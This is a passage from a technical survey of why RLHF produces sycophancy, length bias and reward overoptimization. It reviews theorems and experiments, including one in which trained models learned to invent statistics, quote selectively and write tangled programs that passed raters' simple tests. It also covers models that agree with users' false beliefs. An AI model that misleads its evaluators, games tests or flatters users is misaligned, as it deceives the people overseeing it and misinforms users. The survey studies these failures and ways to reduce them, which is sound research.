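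| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on public votes from the website Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
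| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the second reward model, raters choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The trained models learned to invent statistics, quote the passage selectively, and write tangled programs that passed the simple tests a rater would try. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness rose and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. This control is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

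The experiment did not test the theorem. Wen and colleagues take their hypothesis from Skalse and colleagues' paper on hackable rewards and do not cite Lang and colleagues. Lang and colleagues mention the experiment in a later revision of their own paper, as being in line with their idea. A test of the theorem would have varied how much the raters could see, for example by giving some an hour instead of three minutes, and checked whether the deception decreased. The programming task also had no learned reward for the theorem to apply to, because its reward was a pair of fixed tests that imitated what raters do.

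The theorem is still a conditional warning of what Wen and colleagues found. It came first and correctly implies that the gap between appearance and truth will widen. It also rules out policies that are worse than the best one but look no better to the rater. But nobody could have measured in advance what raters believe about the things they fail to see, and the theorem applies to hurried raters only if what they had no time to check counts as unseen. For agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs, which researchers had documented by 2022, the theorem is at most a later explanation.

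### How a tilt in the reward becomes agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the most complete theory of sycophancy itself. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses that belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem gives the exact change in the probability of agreement when training reaches the optimum with the KL penalty:

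$$P_{\text{tuned}}(A=1) - P_{\text{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)} .$$

The covariance is positive if answers that agree tend to have larger exponential weights than answers that correct. The average of $A$ under the exact solution is the reference model's average of $A\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z(x)$. Subtracting the reference model's average of $A$ gives the formula. The proof uses nothing specific to sycophancy, so the formula also holds for politeness or any other trait that an answer either has or lacks.

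Suppose 40% of the reference model's answers agree with the user and receive a reward of 1.0, while the rest correct the user and receive 0.6. With an optimization strength of $1/\beta = 2$, the weights are $0.4 \times e^{2} = 2.96$ for agreeing and $0.6 \times e^{1.2} = 1.99$ for correcting, so the tuned model agrees 60% of the time.

If the optimization is weak, agreement rises when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average reward the mean gap. The rise is roughly $1/\beta$ times the mean gap, times the share of agreeing answers, times the share of correcting ones. In the example this gives $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.19$, close to the exact rise of 0.20.

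The formula also implies that optimization has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model is effectively immune, but this holds only when optimization is weak. The table keeps the rewards at 1.0 and 0.6.

| $\beta$ | Optimization strength | Agreement, if the reference model agrees 40% of the time | Agreement, if it agrees 2% of the time |
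|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 83% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 97% | 53% |

Strong optimization can also reduce agreement where weak optimization increases it. Suppose that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 10% are excellent and have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers then have a mean reward 0.7 higher than corrections. Optimization at a strength of 0.5 raises agreement from 40% to 45%, but at a strength of 2 it lowers agreement to 11%, because the few excellent corrections now receive most of the probability. A developer who checks only average rewards could therefore wrongly expect agreement to rise.

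A third theorem covers best-of-$n$ sampling and holds without any assumption about training. The change in agreement depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction, and 40% of the samples agree, the highest-scoring of four samples agrees 87% of the time.

### From raters' choices to the tilt

The next theorems trace the gap back to the raters. Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer $y_1$ agrees with the false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer:

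$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right],$$

where both answers come from the reference model. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are unlimited comparisons, the mean gap in the fitted reward equals $B$. In the example, raters who pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time produce the gap of 0.4. The 6-point advantage that Sharma and colleagues found for the strongest features corresponds to a gap of 0.24. That looks harmless, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would raise agreement from 40% to 88%.

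The statistic does not measure bias toward one side of a debate. Raters may reward agreement both with users who praise a policy and with users who attack it, so a data set balanced between the two sides can still teach a model to agree with everyone.

$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then pick the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, yet $B$ is −0.09 because the tenth answer's heavy losses outweigh the others' narrow wins. Under the simple condition, a developer would expect training to reduce agreement. But the covariance theorem shows that agreement falls only if the optimization strength is below about 0.1. At a strength of 2, it rises from 40% to 57%, because training drops the bad answers and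 keeps the mildly popular ones. The bias statistic therefore describes the data better than it predicts the effect of ordinary training.

If raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, $B$ must also exceed an allowance for the fitting error to guarantee a positive mean gap. When all choice probabilities are between 10% and 90%, $B$ must be above 0.22 for an average error of 2 percentage points and above 0.56 for an error of 5 points. A bias of 0.4 is therefore enough for the guarantee with the 2-point error but not with the 5-point error.

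The results of Blank and colleagues show a more serious limit of Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which treats each prompt separately, so only mixed pairs on that prompt can create a gap. A neural network shares its parameters between prompts, so comparisons about neutral subjects can change how it responds to a false belief. The model could therefore become more sycophantic even if $B$ were zero on every prompt in the data.

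### Why more comparisons do not help

As in the earlier example of the confident wrong answer, the fitted gap converges to the value implied by the raters' preferences, here 0.4, so more data makes the error more certain. With only ten comparisons of an agreeing and a correcting answer, there is a 17% chance that most raters happen to pick the correction, which then gets the higher reward. With 1,000 comparisons, that chance is practically zero.

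Asking several people about each pair helps only if each of them is more likely than not to be right. If 40% of raters would pick the false answer, the majority of five picks it 32% of the time, but if 60% would, the majority picks it 68% of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people, which by this arithmetic would reduce errors on easy misconceptions but could increase them on the hardest ones. They also suggest helping raters check answers, which is more promising because it changes each rater's chance of being right.

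Lang and colleagues prove that some errors would remain even if developers knew exactly how their raters form beliefs. In their installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Developers can therefore learn from the rater's choices only the average reward across the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing error messages can fit every choice perfectly.

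In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that strain may be another source of shared error. Many raters work under stress, and some may move between preference comparisons and labelling disturbing material. If strain leads them to favour, say, instant emotional validation, their choices average strained and unstrained judgements. A persistent shift in one direction would not cancel out as random noise does, and checks of agreement between raters would miss it if they all shared it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet measured such a shift. They also note that most public evidence of strain concerns content moderation, not preference comparisons. The hypothesis therefore doesn't yet explain any observed failure.

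### A penalty that cancels the rise

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They look for the policy that is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned model, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. The solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

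where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the reference model's averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. In the example, $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.8}$, so the penalty is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. It lowers the reward for agreeing from 1.0 to 0.6, and agreement stays at 40%.

Keeping agreement at its old level may not be enough, since the reference model is already sycophantic. A penalty of 1.0 would reduce agreement to 17%, but Shapira and colleagues want the smallest change that stops the increase, to keep training's other benefits.

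To apply either penalty, developers need to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. If they could identify these reliably for every prompt, they would hardly need raters to judge facts. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. They did not train a model with it, but they point to Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling by subtracting a similar signal.

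### Tests on open reward models

The theory leaves open how often real reward models favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all of them with three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

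That figure may reflect more than a preference for agreement. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the agreeing ones may have been warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also have no factually correct answer, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

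They then split the prompts by the sign of the mean gap and applied best-of-$n$ sampling to another model, without instructing it to agree or correct. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory implies. This is a fair test of whether the gap predicts the direction of change, since a gap measured on one model's staged answers might not have carried over to another model's natural ones. But the same reward model both defined the two groups and selected the answers, so the result is not independent evidence that the gap caused the change. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point, but comparing two versions cannot show that the gap was responsible.

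Sycophancy had been known for more than three years when this theory appeared, so the covariance theorem and the bias statistic explain it only after the fact, and only where their assumptions hold. They account for the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, because the same reward can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. They also suggest what went wrong with GPT-4o. When developers add two rewards together, their mean gaps also add. If the main reward favours correction by 0.5 and users' ratings favour agreement by 1.0, the combined reward favours agreement on average once the ratings have more than half the weight of the main reward. OpenAI has not published the rewards or their weights, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

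The covariance theorem comes close to a forecast for later training runs. Before training begins, a developer can sample answers from the reference model, score them with the reward model and compute the expected direction of change for any $\beta$. It remains uncertain whether the samples include the rare answers that dominate under strong optimization, and whether training ends near the exact optimum. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the second problem.

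### People who rate answers to their own questions

Some developers collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts, and others use independent raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the first method makes models more sycophantic. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to favour the answer that confirms it, and the person who wrote the prompt is most likely to share it. Raters may also favour a supportive answer out of kindness, without believing it, and using independent raters would not remove that motive.

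Suppose that people who hold a misconception pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it pick that answer 35% of the time. If the raters are the people who wrote the prompts, and all of them hold the misconception, the log-odds of picking the agreeing answer are 1.39. If the raters are strangers and a fifth of them hold the misconception, they pick the agreeing answer 44% of the time, and the log-odds are −0.24. With an optimization strength of 2 and a reference model that agrees 40% of the time, training on the first group's ratings would raise agreement to 91%, and training on the second group's would lower it to 29%.

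The GPT-4o update fits the conjecture, because its added reward came from users who were rating replies to their own messages. But this is weak evidence, because the update was a single product with several rewards. Also, the crowd workers in the experiment of Sharma and colleagues sometimes preferred sycophantic answers even when the misconceptions were other people's. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A developer could test it at little expense by having the people who wrote the prompts and a group of strangers judge the same pairs of answers, and comparing $B$ between the two groups.

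## Length bias: a shortcut the data cannot rule out

Length bias is the easiest of these failures to measure, since it only requires counting words, but it is hard to define, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Stiennon and colleagues noted in 2020 that outputs grew longer after RLHF, and other groups saw the same in later models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), one of the first close studies of length bias, reports that most of them dismissed it as a side effect of PPO.

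### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters in three settings. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack Exchange, readers' upvotes determined which of two technical answers was better. In RLCD, a set of dialogues, a language model wrote both answers under instructions that made one of them worse, so no rater took part.

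"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the gain came from the shift to longer answers. The paper also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI's models, compared these models' answers with the starting model's.

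| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
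| Win rate for the longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The Stack Exchange model depended less on length partly because its answers were already close to the maximum.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. Any preference the simulated raters have for long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the length-only models wrote shorter answers than the longest of eight samples and still won. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the models lengthened their answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment shows that a higher win rate is poor evidence that the learned rewards contained anything but length, though it doesn't prove that they contained nothing else.

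### What reduced it

Singhal and colleagues first changed the PPO stage by tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, penalizing length or discarding long outputs. On WebGPT, three of these changes cut the average output length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the starting model's 100. Reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. Penalizing length stopped the reward from improving at all in two of the three settings, as did discarding long outputs.

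Changing the reward model had larger but less consistent effects. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked well on Stack Exchange, where the tuned model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with those of ordinary PPO.

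Another method added training pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. This reduced the correlation by a third to a half without lowering accuracy, but the tuned models still wrote longer answers than before training. No method worked in all three settings.

RLHF does not always lengthen answers. The most harmless reply is often a short refusal, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO with this reward model did not make answers longer.

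Other reward models show the usual pattern of higher scores for longer answers. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a strong correlation between length and score in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rises steeply with length for short answers, flattens for longer ones and sometimes falls slightly for the longest. A fixed penalty per token therefore corrects some lengths too much and others too little.

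### How DPO lengthens answers

DPO also produces longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two data sets where the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In Anthropic's dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. The tuned models' answers were about twice as long on average.

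Park and colleagues then examined the reward that the tuned policy implies. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. Anyone who checked the implied reward only on the training data would have missed the bias.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ per token from the reward before deriving the DPO loss. This adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the logistic function, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. When the longer answer wins, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so training changes the model less. At matched lengths, the corrected models' win rates were up to 15 to 20 points higher. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length in the first 10% of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. With the penalty,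 the win rate kept improving.

Part of the problem comes from the loss itself. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so raising each token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 2 to an answer of 200 tokens but only 1 to an answer of 100. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length. Its corrected loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

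### Current reward models, and what happens when developers correct them

Length bias persists, but its direction now varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to almost three times the length. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model favoured padding. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, penalized padding and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one.

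Fein and colleagues studied five reward models. In each model's internal activations, they found a direction that separates padded from concise answers, and removed it. In tests where the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-adjusted win rates improved for four of the five models.

Other corrections have failed in ways that their own tests did not detect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published method that estimates the effect of length on reward and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

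Lamparth and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed when they trained without the penalty. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it.

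Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction of length bias from one that goes too far or shifts the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, and changing only the reference model changes the outcome of training. Testers can distinguish the outcomes by testing the tuned model's own answers and measuring other features besides length. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported all the necessary measurements.

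### A reward with two features

Could a theorem have named length in advance? Suppose the true reward is the quality of an answer, with a weight of 1, and length has a weight of 0. For each comparison, take the difference in quality and the difference in length between the two answers. Scale both to a variance of 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. The data matrix, which averages the products of these differences, is

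$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The larger belongs to the direction in which quality and length rise together, and the smaller to the direction in which one rises as the other falls. If $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the errors of the fitted weights along these two directions, the error $E$ that Zhu and colleagues bound satisfies

$$E^2 = 1.9\,e_+^2 + 0.1\,e_-^2 .$$

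For any limit on $E$, the largest possible error along the direction that separates length from quality is $\sqrt{1.9/0.1} \approx 4.4$ times the largest possible error along the other direction. If $E$ is 0.1, $e_+$ is at most 0.07, but $e_-$ can reach 0.32.

| | Weight on quality | Weight on length | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A fit that rewards length | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
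| A fit that penalizes length | 1.22 | −0.22 | 0.1 |

The fit that rewards length looks accurate on the data. But if the model pads an answer by three standard deviations of length without improving it, the fitted reward is too high by 0.67. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution then multiplies the odds of the padded version by about 800, so a version that the reference model gives 1% of the time becomes the tuned model's answer 89% of the time.

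The standard bound measures error with the data matrix, so it includes the weak direction. But the bound is equally consistent with a reward for length and a penalty on it, and it doesn't identify the second feature as length, since the same matrix could describe quality and politeness. In a reward model with 4,096 internal features, a developer could compute the weak directions before training, but they would be mixtures of unnamed quantities. Nobody could check the correlation of 0.9 either, because quality isn't among the measured features.

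The example also shows that imprecision alone is a poor explanation for length bias in a large data set. Estimating the weak direction as precisely as the other takes 19 times as many comparisons, but with two features and 50,000 comparisons, the typical error in the length weight would still be only about 0.02.

If the reward model cannot measure quality exactly, the realizability assumption fails and more data will not remove the error. Suppose the model's measurement of quality includes noise with the same variance as quality. Length is then a more reliable sign of quality than the measurement is, and even with unlimited comparisons, the best fit gives length 4.7 times as much weight.

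### A theorem about features that should not matter

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, come closest to a theorem about length bias, which they name as one of the failures they want to explain. They consider the same kind of policies as Nika and colleagues, and call a feature spurious if raters' preferences don't depend on it.

DPO can give weight to a spurious feature because winning answers have more of it on average than losing ones, or because the feature is correlated with something raters care about. More comparisons from the same source do not remove this weight. In a later post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) add that this weight can arise even if the preference data are not misspecified.

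The bias does not always arise. In the two-feature example with exact readings and Bradley-Terry raters, winners are longer on average and length is correlated with quality, but the two effects cancel, so length gets a weight of zero with unlimited comparisons. The theorem therefore matters only when choices depart from that ideal, as real choices do.

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties (pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature) and picking each winner at random. In the two-feature example, adding one tie for every ordinary comparison would divide the uncertainty in the length weight by about 2.5, whereas doubling the ordinary comparisons would divide it by only 1.4. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar reductions with fewer ties, for example by choosing pairs that the trained model scores most differently.

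*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels ties so that the average difference in style between winners and losers is zero. Style remains correlated with quality, which may also explain why balancing the RLCD data had so little effect.

### Three causes that need different theory

If raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers, more data will only confirm the preference, as with sycophancy. Automated raters can have the same preference. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on labels from a simple rule based on model size. A theory of length bias that comes from raters' preferences has to describe the raters. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues applies directly, with long answers in place of sycophantic ones.

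*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models on answers that a language model had rewritten to add one feature, such as length or jargon, while changing little else. Preference models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, the average correlation with the added feature was +0.36 for reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's choices. For length, the original training labels showed about the same weak relation as these people's choices, so the reward models had not simply copied a strong preference from the data.

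Singhal and colleagues offer a clue to how this happens. Their reward models were unsure about most training pairs, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. To explain this, a theory has to describe which features a network learns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a theorem about this for a simplified model of a neural network. Early in training, the model learns a misleading feature faster than the features that matter if the misleading feature is simple enough and agrees with the labels often enough. The theorem does not concern preference learning, and nobody has yet extended it to reward models.

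The loss can favour long answers even if raters are indifferent to length. Theorists have made the most progress on this cause of length bias because studying it requires only an analysis of the loss.

### How much length is legitimate

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate goal, because longer answers can contain more information. If so, a correlation between reward and length isn't evidence of bias. Fein and colleagues found that one newer reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores on a general benchmark (a correlation of 0.27) but penalized padding in mathematics.

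We cannot tell from the comparisons how much length is worth. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. If the additional text was worth 0.23 to readers, there was no bias. If it was worth nothing, the whole gap was bias, and if it was worth 0.4, raters undervalued it. The Bradley-Terry fit is the same in all three cases. Longer answers can also win more often when raters ignore length, as in the two-feature example, where they win about 65% of the time.

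The size of the bias is therefore undefined without a standard from outside the data. Fein and colleagues use correctness, and Bharadwaj and colleagues use people's judgements of controlled pairs. These standards can give different results. A reader may reasonably dislike a padded solution to a simple problem, and a reward model that penalizes such a solution is wrong only when it prefers an incorrect one.

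### Grades

| Theory | Date | Grade for length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for linear rewards | January 2023 | No bearing |
| DPO's sensitivity to length | September 2024 | Later explanation, for DPO |
| Covariance theorem, applied to length | 2026 | Later explanation where raters like length |
| Spurious features in DPO | May 2026 | Later explanation where choices depart from the Bradley-Terry ideal |
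| Limits of fixed tests for corrections | May 2026 | No bearing, because it implies no direction |

None of these theorems came before the first observations of length bias. Developers could still have predicted the effect of raters' preference for length before training, using the same calculation as in the invented theorem about numbered lists. If the WebGPT figure were a constant bonus for length, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about ten. But no theorem identified length as the feature to count.

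## What to ask of the next theorem

Few of the theorems above contain anything that a developer could have measured before training. Some recent work comes closer to this.

### A ceiling set by drift and data

Aouad and colleagues asked how much quality a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons if the tuned model may drift at most $K$ nats from the reference model. In their model, the true reward of every possible answer is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all answers relevant, so $p$ indicates how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. They prove that the average gain over the reference model, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at most

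$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. A model that picks answers without any information about their rewards gains nothing on average, and $K$ limits how far the tuned model can depart from such a model. A standard inequality then bounds the gain by $K/t + t/2$ for any positive $t$, where the second term comes from the normal distribution of rewards. Minimizing over $t$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2K}$.

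A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The model can therefore do no better than the best of about $2pM$ random draws from a normal distribution, and the average value of that best draw grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $2pM$.

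The table shows the ceiling for $p = 0.001$.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain, in standard deviations | Drift beyond which the data are the limit, in nats | Best-of-$n$ with the same drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 165 answers |
| 300,000 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 1,600 answers |
| 3,000,000 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 16,000 answers |

Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by only 17%. A developer knows $M$ and can measure $K$, but nobody has measured $p$. A tenfold error in $p$ changes the ceiling as much as a tenfold change in the amount of data.

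Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can produce a gain of the same order as the ceiling. That result requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, so at $p = 0.001$ it requires at least 8 million comparisons.

The theorem establishes a ceiling on quality but not the later fall. Once the data are the limiting factor, the bound stays flat as $K$ grows. The proof that the ceiling is nearly reachable uses a learned reward that is the best possible estimate given the data, so its average equals the average true reward, and allowing more drift can never make the answers worse. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ risks overoptimization, but they base this on earlier experiments.

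They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they used best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The fit remained good when random noise changed a third of the labels.

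A curve in plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ only doubles, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. If the gain rose from 1 to 2 over that range, the two formulas would predict gains of 2.6 and 2.7 at 30 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also fitted the height and slope of each curve to the results, so the test is of the law's shape, not the ceiling of 3.6. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the improvement could come from the greater variety of prompts.

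The law and its test appeared in the same paper in September 2026, so the test was not a prediction. Aouad and colleagues left experiments with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work. The law is still better suited to forecasting than most earlier theorems, because it gives a number and two of its inputs are known.

### A check on the reward model

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the reference model's answers to a prompt. Developers can estimate it in an afternoon by sampling some answers and scoring them.

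Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose the reference model gives one good answer and one bad answer, each half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.25 for the first and 0.0001 for the second.

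The main theorem of Razin and colleagues gives a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so it is about 14 times longer for the second reward model. Low variance slows training because reinforcement learning shifts probability according to differences in score. If the differences are tiny, so is the gradient, and the proof shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly during training.

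A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with a very inaccurate one raises it quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, which no language model has. The conclusion reverses for best-of-$n$ sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the ranking of answers matters.

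The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and took the true rewards from a strong reward model. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of these and the true reward, all rescaled to a common range.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
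|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained on existing answers from other sources | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward after one pass was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy on the model's own answers was −0.28, but the squeezed model, which the researchers included to show that an accurate reward can improve a model slowly, lowers that figure. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

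This comes close to predicting one failure, training that barely improves the model. It implies that lower reward variance makes this failure more likely, and a developer can compare several reward models before training any language model. But the theorem gives no threshold below which variance is too low, and high variance does not prevent overoptimization. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues also tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much. In longer runs with learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

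### Theories of who is rating

Most of the theorems treat the raters as one person with one reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns when choices depend on information the model isn't given, such as who the rater is or what instructions the rater had. The paper calls this information hidden context.

"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another. The rule ignores how much each voter cares. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose a fifth of the customers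 are low-income and value the information at 10, while the others value it at −1. The average value is 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the raters prefer other content, so training removes the information.

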